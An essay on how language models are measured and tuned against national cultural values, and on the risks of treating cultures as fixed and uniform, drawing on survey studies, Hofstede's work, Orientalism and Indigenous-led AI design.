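A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If most of the writers think a grown woman chooses her own husband, the model becomes more likely to produce sentences that assume it. English dominates these collections. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) report in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people but made up 93% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. A language's presence online also affects how well a model reflects its speakers' values. Libovický (2026) cites a study in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that tested GPT-4o on the values of different societies and found error rates five times as high for languages with little digital text as for those with plenty.

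Developers then ask people to compare the model's answers and train it to give more of the kind these raters prefer, so the raters' views on, say, contradicting a parent can become part of the model. Most developers also write down how they want the model to behave and train it accordingly.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much each stage contributes. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5-turbo gave much more secular answers than GPT-3, and guessed that the raters' own values were part of the reason. OpenAI has published even less about how it trained later models.

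### Scoring a model against a country

To measure cultural alignment, researchers usually ask a model questions from the World Values Survey and compare its answers with those of people in a country. Libovický describes one of the simplest scores. Researchers convert each answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and average the squared differences between the model's answers and the country's averages, so a lower score means a closer match.

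Here is an example with three real survey questions and invented numbers:

| Question | Country's average | Model's average | Both on a 0–1 scale | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? (1 to 10) | 8.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.09 |
| How justifiable is abortion? (1 to 10) | 2.8 | 7.3 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.25 |
| How proud are you of your nationality? (1 = very, 4 = not at all) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.04 |

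The score is (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04) ÷ 3, or about 0.127. For comparison, Libovický calculated the same score between pairs of countries, using many more questions, and got 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. If someone tells the model which country to represent and its answers change to 7.3, 3.7 and 1.6, each is then 0.1 away from the country's average on the 0–1 scale. The score falls to 0.01, about the same as for the United States and Britain.

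A high score based on averages can be misleading. The country's average of 2.8 on abortion could come from 80% of people answering 1 and 20% answering 10. A model that always answered 3 would then score almost perfectly on that question, even though nobody gave that answer. Some researchers therefore compare the whole spread of answers.

Libovický also checks whether a model's answers to different questions are linked in the same way as people's. For example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. In one set-up, a small model from the French company Mistral scored 0.022 against American averages, which is within the range for pairs of Western countries. But in how its answers were linked, the model differed from Americans more than any two countries in the comparison differed from each other.

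Other studies use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten survey questions to a position on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. The alignment score is the distance between the model's position and the country's. In Tao and colleagues' version, the two axes captured only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can have the same position as a country and still give answers that differ considerably from those of its people.

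### Telling the model which country to represent

The easiest way to change a model's answers is to name a country in the prompt. Tao and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They first asked each model to answer as an average human being, then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 map units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

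When GPT-4o was told to answer as a person from a particular country, its average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Depending on the model, naming the country left the distance unchanged or increased it for between 19% and 29% of countries. A company that added the user's country to every prompt would therefore have made GPT-4o a worse match for some users, including Finns.

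Newer models do better at describing countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries. Each model estimated what share of a population would choose each survey answer. When no country was named, the estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the country's latest survey position, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. (The scale differs from the one Tao and colleagues used.) The models placed Iran most accurately and Thailand least accurately, and four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

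The values that the models attributed to a country were often out of date. On average, they were closest to a survey taken between 4.5 and 7 years before the latest one, though this estimate is rough because the surveys are several years apart. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the change. They did worse on six countries that had turned back towards earlier values. The model reproduced both the turn and at least half of the movement in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. A health assistant built on such a model might recommend a custom that its patients' children no longer follow.

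The wording of the prompt matters too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of mentioning a country: telling the model that the user came from there, asking it to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction worked best for three of the four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's average gap from the survey answers was 0.34 with no country named, 0.34 when the prompt gave the user's country, 0.31 when the model answered as a person from there and 0.27 when it predicted that person's answer. Asking in the local language without naming a country brought one model slightly closer to the survey answers and moved the other three further away.

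A model can correctly predict what most Egyptians would say about a daughter's career and still give an Egyptian the same advice it would give anyone else. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports the same gap. This isn't always a fault, since an Egyptian who asks a model for advice may want something other than the majority Egyptian view. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adjust its answers when a user merely mentions a country.

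### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They asked the models to answer as particular people, described by country, age, sex, education and so on, and compared the models' answers with those people's real ones. Alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

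But the models also became much worse at telling countries apart. Zhang and colleagues used a diversity score to measure how much answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma-2 gained about two points of alignment, but its diversity score fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave nearly everyone the same answers.

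The fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than people did. This can improve a model's alignment score because the score compares single answers. Suppose 60% of a group say yes to a question and 40% say no. A model that always says yes agrees with 60% of them, while one that says yes 60% of the time, as the group does, agrees with only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

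These were small models, and each learned from only 20 people per country. A larger model trained on more people, and scored on the whole spread of answers, might keep more of the variety, but it would still learn only what people tell interviewers. Libovický cites a 2025 study that found training on the survey could make a model portray cultures as more alike and damage its factual knowledge.

### Text and ratings from the community

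A developer can instead train a model on what a community writes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that compared models' answers to questions in Arabic and English with survey results. The models matched a culture better when the questions were in its main language and the models' training text suited that culture.

Training on more local text does not guarantee local values, however. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models from several countries on the cultural map. Three Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese text, landed on the self-expression side, as the American models did. The researchers could not place AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, because it refused to answer the question about national pride. They asked every question in English, which may have hidden some of what the models had learned from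 Chinese and Arabic. A model's country of origin can also be a poor guide to its values. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study which found that GPT-4, an American model, matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

Online text may represent only part of a community. Smart and colleagues note that internet access favours men, city dwellers, and richer and more educated people. Some languages have several competing ways of writing, and others have none. A model trained on everything online in such a language might learn a good deal about young men in the capital and very little about the grandmother who uses the clinic. Smart and colleagues therefore recommend working in partnership with a language's speakers, including on who consents to the collection of text.

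Ratings have similar problems. A developer could pay people in the town to compare answers about family disagreements, and their ratings would be better evidence of what they want from an assistant than a survey about God and abortion. But the developer would have to find older raters and ask some of them without their relatives present. Raters might also prefer a polite answer that tells a patient less.

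### Letting the community write the principles

A community could also write the principles the model follows. The clinic's patients might agree on a rule such as "Before discussing a diagnosis with relatives, ask the patient which of them may hear it." A developer could train the model on examples that follow the rule, or include the rule in the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation.

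This differs from fitting a model to a survey because people say what they want the assistant to *do*. A devout patient may think God is very important and still not want religious messages in a prescription reminder. People can also see the rule, argue about it and change it later. It is still hard to decide who speaks for a community, and the wording matters because if the town writes only "respect the family", the model will have to fill in the details from whatever it learned elsewhere.

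The community's power also depends on the company that owns the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company's published principles, the Model Spec, work. Models should follow a "chain of command" that includes the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company says that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated the goal of models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers", and those needs can differ from place to place.

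Under this approach, local values can enter through instructions. The clinic could tell its assistant to invite relatives into conversations, and a patient could ask it not to. But a model also needs defaults for when nobody has given it instructions, and those still come from the company and the training data. The clinic may also give instructions that its patients did not choose.

Anthropic calls its statement of principles for its model, Claude, a constitution. Jeripity Venkata says Anthropic's training encodes individual autonomy, and suggests that this helps explain why Claude's advice was more individualist than the survey benchmarks. The study's results make this explanation doubtful. Claude was on average 0.89 points more individualist than the benchmarks, and GPT-5.4, which a different company trained under different principles, was 0.92 points more. Something the two models share,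 such as much of their training text, is a more likely cause.

### Whether a model can "have" a culture's values

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that alignment scores often depend on arbitrary choices by the researcher. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

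Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued people's lives differently depending on nationality. The original study had made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues also found that it favoured some countries when forced to choose, but it chose "no preference" every time they added that option.

Naming a country in the prompt did not solve the problem. Even when software had optimised the prompts, the models' answers differed from people's answers almost twice as much, on average, as the answers of people in different countries differed from one another. Brazilians' answers, for example, were a better guide to what Nigerians think than the answers of a model told to respond as a Nigerian.

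Nguyen and Ahmad found similar instability in a test of twelve models. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 map units, as far as some countries are from each other. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, rewording and chance caused more variation than there was between models, so ranking models by how Western they are is unwise. This result is weaker evidence against a lean that all the models share, because when models agree with one another, even slight variation in their answers can exceed the differences between them. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on its self-expression side.

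Researchers who use surveys can reply that better methods remove much of the instability. Daryani and colleagues asked for estimated percentages and averaged ten runs, and they cite a 2026 study in which rewording the prompts hardly changed such estimates. Human survey answers also depend on the wording and the options, and social scientists still use surveys. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not show such tests to be "fundamentally invalid".

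This reply defends the claim that models can estimate a country's answers, but it doesn't show that a model *has* those values. If a woman tells an interviewer that family comes first, we expect that to affect how she treats her mother and what she tells a friend. Models often lack this connection between stated values and behavior. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a study in which the values that researchers drew out of models with three common techniques only weakly matched how the models behaved in situations where those values mattered. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in English and Russian, warns that its scores describe a model's responses to its 225 items, not the culture of the country that built the model.

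A company that advertises an assistant "with Jordanian values" should therefore say which survey questions it used, how it worded them and how old the survey was. It should also test the advice the assistant gives. Jeripity Venkata did this with personal dilemmas and found that the models were 1.85 points more individualist than the benchmarks on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage, but 0.26 points *less* individualist on whether to challenge a manager. The models favoured standing up to parents but deferring to a boss, so even "Western values" is too simple a description of their advice.

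### When a model plays a nationality

A model asked to answer as someone from a particular country may rely on stereotypes because they are the easiest information to find. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier research in which naming a country led models to give stereotyped reasons for their answers. In their own study, naming a country improved the models' answers most on conspicuous subjects such as religion and gender roles, and much less on trust in institutions and democracy. For example, a model may correctly describe Egyptians as more religious on average than Swedes but give a poor account of what Egyptians think of their courts.

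Japan was the only country whose users received advice *less* individualist than the benchmark. Jeripity Venkata thinks stereotypes explain this odd result, and that the models may have relied on an old image of Japanese people as obedient and group-minded. This is plausible, but the benchmark is also questionable. It ranks Japan as the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States, partly because Japanese people accept divorce and are not very religious. Someone with those attitudes can still put their family's wishes first.

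The user's language can itself change a model's advice. When users stated their country, Claude's advice was more collectivist in their own language than in English, while Gemini's was more individualist. A bilingual patient in Delhi might therefore get different advice about an arranged marriage in Hindi and in English, and the direction of the difference would depend on which company's model the clinic used.

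Newer models at least distinguish more clearly between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave all countries similar scores, near the middle of the scales. Daryani and colleagues found much less of this clustering in 2026. But the clinic's assistant could not learn what the grandmother wants even from an accurate national average.

### Invented tradition

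A model can also make up a tradition. In a hypothetical case, a student in Addis Ababa has to research local folktales for class. She finds little online, and the people she asks can't help much, so she turns to a chatbot. She uses English because the chatbot works badly in Amharic. It produces a story about a hero of the Amhara region famous for his courage and selflessness. She hands in the story and fails, because Ethiopian folklore has no such tale or hero.

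This case is hypothetical, but language models are known to invent things, and they are likely to do so here. A model that has seen few Ethiopian folktales and thousands of European and American hero stories can produce a plausible mixture with an Ethiopian name. The student cannot easily check the answer because there are few written sources, which is why she asked the chatbot.

Alignment scores would not detect the mistake, because a model could match Ethiopian survey answers on God, abortion and national pride exactly and still make up the hero. Naming the country might make things worse by leading the model to add Ethiopian details to an invented story. If students and websites repeated the tale, it could also end up in the training data for later models, where it would look like evidence.

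A storyteller in Gondar who made up a new hero would be adding to Amhara culture, and her listeners could decide whether to repeat the story. The chatbot instead presents its tale as one that Amhara people already tell. A developer could reduce the risk by having the model tell users when it has no such story, or by limiting it to tales it can trace to a named collection or teller. The second approach requires someone to record the tales first, with the tellers' agreement.

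## Treating a culture as fixed and uniform

Cultural essentialism means treating a culture as having a fixed core that all its members share and that explains what they do. A designer can make this mistake even while getting every story and custom right, so it differs from the factual error of the chatbot that invented an Amhara hero. Critics find essentialism in the claim that animism makes Japan friendly to robots, in accounts that present Ubuntu as what all Africans believe, and in language models that role-play a person of a given nationality.

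The charge is hard to prove or answer while it stays general. It becomes testable when divided into four assumptions:

1. The culture has clear borders, so that each person is either inside it or outside it.
2. Its members agree with one another.
3. It does not change, except on the surface.
4. It causes what its members do.

Some groups come close to meeting some of these conditions. A religious order, for example, has clearer borders and more agreement than a nation of fifty million people, because its members join formally and promise to keep its rules.

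People can generalise about a group without treating its culture as fixed and uniform. "Most families in this town decide about treatment together" is a claim about a proportion of families in one place at one time, and a nurse who believes it can still ask a grandmother what she wants. The problem begins when people explain away exceptions. If the grandmother insists on deciding alone and somebody says she has become Westernised, then by that reasoning no patient could ever be evidence against the claim. Japanese engineers protected their picture of Japan in the same way when they told Jennifer Robertson that asking about women's work was a Western way of thinking.

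### Where one culture ends

Most research on culture and robots defines culture by nationality. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, object that this ignores subcultures, hides detail, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. If a German care home set up its robot by nationality, for example, the German setting might not suit a Syrian widow who lives there. If the staff chose the Syrian setting instead, they would be assuming that she has kept habits she may have been glad to leave behind.

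Many national borders never followed cultural lines. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, give the example of Nigeria, which British officials created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. In some regions, people on both sides of a border live in almost the same way, while people within one country differ greatly. Grouping countries into larger units does not solve the problem. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about what they wanted from a social robot. Preferences differed across cultures, but also within countries of similar cultural background, so a robot with a single "Arab" setting would miss some of these differences.

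Country is a reasonable stand-in for culture when people within each country are alike and people in different countries are not. Taras and colleagues accept that there are reasons to expect this, since school systems, media and political institutions often stop at the border. For the clinic assistant, country is the right unit for the law on consent, but a poor one for dialect or for how to address an old woman.

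### What a difference in averages predicts

Suppose researchers ask people in two cities, A and B, how much they want relatives involved in medical decisions. Scores in both cities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but B's average is half a standard deviation higher. Statisticians conventionally call this a medium-sized difference (*d* = 0.5). A newspaper could truthfully report that people in B are more family-minded.

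The two curves cross halfway between the averages, a quarter of a standard deviation from each. The area they share is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Here that is 2Φ(−0.25) = 2 × 0.401, or about 80%.

A random person from B has about a 64% chance of scoring higher than a random person from A. The difference between them (B's score minus A's) has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that it is above zero is Φ(*d*/√2) = Φ(0.354), or about 0.64.

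| Gap between the averages (*d*) | Overlap of the two groups | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher | Share of all variation that lies between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 76% | 20% |
| 2.0 | 32% | 92% | 50% |

The last column assumes two groups of equal size, for which the share is (*d*²/4) ÷ (1 + *d*²/4).

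Suppose the assistant brings in relatives for every patient in B and for none in A, and that the right choice for each patient depends on which side of the crossing point her score falls. With *d* = 0.5, choosing by city would suit about 60% of patients. Asking each patient a single question at the first appointment would probably do much better.

The same gap matters more at the extremes. About 2.3% of people in A score at least two standard deviations above A's average, and so might want their relatives to decide everything. In B, about 6.7% score that high, nearly three times the share in A. A health ministry deciding how many family meeting rooms to build should therefore look at the averages, even though they are a poor guide to what any one patient wants.

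### How much variation lies between countries

Real estimates for the last column come mostly from work in the tradition of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher whose 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* scored countries on four dimensions. Power distance is how much people accept unequal power. Individualism is how much they act as individuals rather than as members of groups. Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous unclear situations make them, and masculinity is how much they value competition and success over care and warm relationships.

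Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used this framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values was within countries and about 20% was between them. If 20% of the variation were between two groups of equal size, their averages would be a full standard deviation apart. That is a large gap, but if one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group would still score higher about a quarter of the time.

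Other estimates of country's influence are even lower. Hofstede acknowledged that country of residence accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey, and a later re-analysis of his data put the figure at between 1% and 7%, depending on the question. The estimates differ partly because each data point in the pooled analysis is the average of a whole sample, and averaging cancels out much of the variation between people. The 4.2% refers to individual answers, which also vary because people misread questions or answer carelessly. The true share for a person's settled values may therefore lie between 4.2% and the pooled estimate.

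The pooled analysis also grouped the Arab countries into one region and the African countries other than South Africa into another. Differences between, say, Ghana and Kenya therefore counted as variation within a region, which makes countries look less distinct than they are. But the correction for this would have to be very large for nationality to be a good guide to an individual.

Countries may differ little in their values because people everywhere agree, or because people within each country disagree so much that national averages hardly matter. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. They used three datasets, two of which covered more than 60 countries each. People across countries gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Of the values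 studied, only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that people within a culture share and that distinguishes them from people in other cultures.

Fischer and Schwartz conclude that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values. A defender of cultural difference can accept this and point out that people who share a value may act on it differently. Two sons who both put their mother's welfare first could get identical scores on a survey of values, even if one insists that the doctor tell her the diagnosis and the other begs the doctor to hide it.

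Differences are also larger on some subjects than on others. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"* (Saucier et al., 2015) compared answers from 8,883 people in 33 countries to questions drawn from nearly 50 measures. Countries differed most on matters such as religion and family roles, and less on the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. Almost all the participants were college students, who may resemble one another across countries more than their compatriots do, so differences between the wider populations could be larger. A company that tunes its assistant to a country's individualism score may be adjusting for something that varies less, while ignoring differences over fasting or who looks after an aged parent.

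Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free and oppressed societies than of national cultures. In Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*, Taras says that he could predict people's values fairly accurately from their income, but would probably get them wrong from their nationality. A firm that trains American lawyers to expect less individualism from Chinese lawyers may therefore be giving them the wrong idea of the people they will work with.

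A designer who grouped people by wealth or occupation instead of nationality could make the same mistakes, because people within those groups also disagree with one another. Dividing people more finely also has a drawback. Taras and colleagues observe that smaller regions are more uniform internally but harder to tell apart, and that values may differ even between mailroom staff and executives in the same building.

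### From a national score to a robot

Hofstede's scores appeal to roboticists because numbers are easy to put into a program. One group recommended that a robot stand closer to Arabs than to Germans, reasoning that Germany scores as individualist and the Arab world as collectivist, and that individualists keep a greater distance. This advice was based on the small experiment, reviewed by Lim and colleagues, in which the difference was no longer clear once the robots began to talk.

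Other researchers used national masculinity scores to work out how a robot should look. Their experiment had 36 participants each from Germany, Korea and China, with an average age of about 24. The reasoning from score to appearance is weak in several places. The original scores came from employees in information technology, who may not resemble their compatriots. The reasoning also depends on the national average applying to whoever meets the robot, and on a taste for competition translating into a taste in faces or casings, which nothing in the definition of masculinity implies. The label also adds the stereotype that ambition is male and care is female, which a designer could easily carry over into the robot's body.

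Hofstede answered critics by saying that his model is suitable only for comparing nations. Applying a national average to an individual is an ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating a fact about a group as a fact about each member. His answer is a good defence of using the scores for some purposes, such as studying whether countries with high power distance have more corruption. It does not justify using them to decide how a robot should behave towards an individual.

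A designer can fairly reply that a robot has to choose some distance when it first approaches a stranger, and that a weak guess is better than none. The strength of this defence depends on how long the encounter lasts and whether the robot can correct itself. A robot giving directions in a shopping centre can start from a local average and stop when the person steps back. But if a robot helps the same old man dress every morning for three years, it should no longer be relying on his nationality by the second week.

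### Change and cause

The surveys that showed language models to be out of date are also evidence that cultures change. People can also live by more than one set of customs at once. Coeckelbergh describes Africans who move to a city or abroad and keep in touch with rural relatives through WhatsApp while becoming part of a more individualistic environment. Describing them as only communal or only individualist would leave out part of how they live.

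A robot can change a custom. Coeckelbergh compares social robots to words, whose meaning, according to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, depends on how people use them in shared activities. A robot that serves coffee has to follow the local way of serving it, or people will think it is broken. But it might also introduce a new ritual that people come to like. A designer who aims only to match existing practice overlooks this possibility and may underestimate how much the robot will disrupt that practice.

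The fourth assumption, about causes, is harder to test because "culture" can seem to explain anything. Saying that Japanese players exploit cooperative machines less than Americans do because of Japanese culture only restates the difference between the two countries, unless the explanation also identifies what in the culture affects the players and how.

A better explanation names something that people learn from and that others could change. Taras and colleagues describe a test of the idea, which they attribute to the sociologist Max Weber, that children's stories instil a desire to achieve. Researchers compared schoolbooks in two German states, Baden-Württemberg and Bremen, and found the link they expected between images of achievement in the books and children's motivation. Taras and colleagues note that recording which book each classroom used would be more precise still. This kind of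 explanation can be tested and found false, and it does not imply that children in Bremen share a fixed nature.

Differences in wealth and security may also explain differences in values. Richer and more secure people depend less on a group, so theorists expect them to be more individualist. If they're right, some apparent cultural differences are partly due to income, as may have been the case among the families in Addis Ababa who paid their relatives' medical bills. But the evidence linking wealth to values is mostly correlational, so it doesn't show which causes the other.

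### Orientalism and the flattering stereotype

The best-known account of how a people comes to be pictured as fixed and uniform is *Orientalism* (1978), by the literary scholar Edward Said. He argued that European scholars, writers and officials had described "the Orient" as a single, unchanging and irrational place, the opposite of Europe. This description helped to justify colonial rule, and it reflected how Europeans wished to see themselves more than it reflected Egypt or India.

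In the 1990s, the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins used the term "techno-Orientalism" for a newer version of Orientalism. As Japanese companies overtook Western ones in cars and electronics, Western films, novels and journalism began to portray Japan as a land of machines, highly advanced but cold and less than human. Like the older portrayals of a backward Orient that Said described, this futuristic one presented a uniform culture as the opposite of the West.

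Milder forms of this contrast survive in research. Lim and colleagues aim to get beyond the usual division of East and West in their review, but they report an account in which Western thought seeks systematic understanding and has gone through major changes, while Eastern thought is holistic and has developed more continuously. "East" here covers both Asia and the Middle East, and the examples include Japanese animism, even though Japanese religion has changed a great deal. Describing Asian thought as more continuous than European thought is close to what Said objected to, even when the writer admires Asian traditions.

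A stereotype does not become more accurate because it is flattering. The idea that Japanese people love robots relies on the same four assumptions as the idea that they behave like robots, and it fits some of the evidence poorly. Bartneck (2008), in *Who like androids more*, found that, on average, American participants liked the robots they were shown more than Japanese participants did, and that the Japanese participants strongly preferred conventional robots to lifelike androids.

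Praising a culture can also do harm. It sets a standard that people can fail to meet, so a woman in Osaka who finds a care robot creepy may seem less Japanese. It can become an excuse for giving people less. For example, a company that admires Africans for being communal might accept a chief's signature in place of individual consent. The same supposed trait can also be treated as a fault when attitudes change, and people once praised as harmonious may be criticized as conformist.

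Western authors risk treating Ubuntu as one fixed thing whenever they write about it. Coeckelbergh calls this "Africanism", by analogy with Orientalism, and adds that African philosophers have sometimes done it themselves. He thinks authors should continue despite the danger, because intercultural work would otherwise be impossible. He recommends acknowledging plurality and mixture, and quotes Kwasi Wiredu's expectation that any African synthesis for modern life will combine indigenous and Western elements, and perhaps some from the East. This advice is sensible but limited, because an author can acknowledge diversity in one paragraph and ignore it for the rest of the article. Taras and colleagues complain that authors in management research do this when they add a passage on the limits of national scores and then use the scores anyway.

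### When simplifying is fair

Defenders of Ubuntu and similar traditions can object that critics apply a double standard. Every ethical theory simplifies, and theories from Africa can be judged by their arguments, as European ones are. Hardly anyone calls Kant's theory of the dignity of rational beings essentialist because many Germans break its rule against lying or because German villages had other moral ideas. Nobody asks a utilitarian to show that most English people want to maximise happiness.

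This is right, and it justifies using a tradition as a source of moral argument, but not as a basis for predictions about users. A hospital's ethics committee may adopt a principle from Ubuntu because its members find the reasons for it convincing, without first surveying southern Africa. But a bank that offers only shared accounts in Durban because "Africans are communal" makes the same mistake as a bank that offers only individual accounts in Hamburg because of Kant. The double standard also works in the other direction, since writers who take care over the diversity of Africa often contrast it with "Western individualism", overlooking Catholic villages, trade unions and Scandinavian welfare states.

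A related reply is that a theory scholars have reconstructed from a tradition can be sound, as Metz's principle can, even if few people have ever held it. An argument can use this reply if its conclusion still follows when the name of the people is removed. "Illness damages relationships, so a hospital should ask patients whom they want beside them" passes this test. "Ubuntu requires family consent, so patients here will accept it" fails because it depends on what patients here believe.

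The last reply is that a group may present itself as united for political reasons, because governments and companies find it easier to ignore a hundred separate complaints than one joint complaint. The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak wrote in the 1980s of a "strategic" use of essentialism, in which people act as if they shared an essence for a definite political aim, while knowing that they don't. For example, the speakers of a minority language might tell a technology company that "our people" refuse to have their recordings used for training, even though some of them may not mind. If they negotiated one by one, the company could start with those willing to agree.

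The case for strategic essentialism covers statements that a group makes on its own behalf, for a stated purpose, and that its members can dispute and withdraw. It doesn't entitle a company to treat such a statement as a description of every member, or to build an assistant that assumes they are all traditional. Strategic essentialism can also harm people inside the group. Leaders who need to appear united have a reason to silence a woman who says that the custom they are defending harms her, and they may tell her to wait until the campaign is over. Spivak, who coined the phrase, later distanced herself from it because people were using it to excuse ordinary essentialism.

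## Indigenous-led design and who may use a tradition

A designer who borrows a tradition can keep the parts that suit the product and drop the rest. When the people who hold a tradition direct a project, they can turn down a buyer, keep some knowledge out of the system, or withhold a product that an engineer would have released.

### Machines as relatives

Many Indigenous peoples count animals, stones or mountains among their relatives and have rules for treating them properly. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) ask whether AI systems could be relatives too. They were replying to a manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito, which they thought still put human well-being first. They fear that people who build machines as slaves will also treat one another worse, and they point out that scientists and preachers once declared Indigenous people non-human.

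Three of the four authors write from the thought of their own people. Noelani Arista, a historian, respells AI as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on the Hawaiian word for the land that feeds people. Archer Pechawis writes as a Plains Cree person, whose language divides things into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate and a television isn't, while certain toys are animate only when a child is playing with them. Suzanne Kite explains that in Lakota thought humans can't create spirits, so no programmer could give a machine one. But stones are ancestors, and computers contain minerals, so anyone who forms a relationship with an AI also forms one with the mines. In Japanese techno-animism, by contrast, there is little discussion of where a robot's metal came from.

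At a dinner party of mostly Native friends, Pechawis proposed accepting AI as kin. Most of them opposed the idea, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that developers had already advanced AI as "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, was more open and immediately worked out how to address an AI as kin. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. But he said he would not treat a baby giraffe as he treats his baby grandchild. Pechawis calls the guests' fears well grounded but still believes that machines are kin.

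The essay's idea of kinship mainly places duties on people who make and use machines. The essay doesn't try to show that machines have minds, and Kite says she is not arguing about which entities deserve relationships. A company could misuse the idea by telling lonely customers that its assistant is family and that leaving it would be unkind. Lewis and colleagues would reject that use, but the risk is a good reason to take the dinner guests seriously.

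### From a sweat lodge to a computer

The essay led to the two workshops in Honolulu in 2019, and *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) collected the results. "Protocol" here means the rules for starting and maintaining a relationship, whether in a ceremony or between a grandparent and a grandchild. Under the paper's seven guidelines, developers should, among other things, answer first to the community they work with, let it control its data, and consider every part of a system, from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth. The participants reviewed the text before publication to make sure it didn't reveal knowledge meant to stay among them.

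Kite and her relatives Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis made the comparison between a computer and a Lakota sweat lodge, a frame of willow poles in which people pray and purify themselves in steam from heated stones. The table shortens their list of steps.

| Step | Sweat lodge | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | Tend the fire for someone else first | Study with people who know computing, ethics and mining |
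| Establish a need | A family or community needs prayer, medicine or purification | Explain why anyone needs the machine |
| Identify everyone affected | People, animals, plants, stones and spirits | Mining communities, the land, the materials, transport workers, builders and users |
| Gather materials | Offer tobacco for whatever you take | Pay fair wages, restore the land and develop devices that need no new materials |
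| Build | Pray at each crossing of the poles | Give the layout of the parts a meaning as well as a function |
| Announce | Hold a feast for the spirit | Name the computer and tell everyone affected what it is for |
| End | Reuse the frame, burn it or return it to the earth | Design for repair and reuse, and take responsibility for the waste |

Labour and environmental groups already demand several of these things, such as fair wages and the right to repair. Others would change what manufacturers do. Supply chain auditors ordinarily check whether miners worked safely, but not whether anyone needed the new machine. If data centre operators had to answer that question, they might keep their old servers for another two years. Stover also says that builders should not take what nature can't replace in a reasonable time, and should look elsewhere before they destroy a whole family of willows. Ore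 does not grow back, so the same rule would eventually end mining for computers, which is what the authors want. Kite acknowledges that some of the steps are currently impossible.

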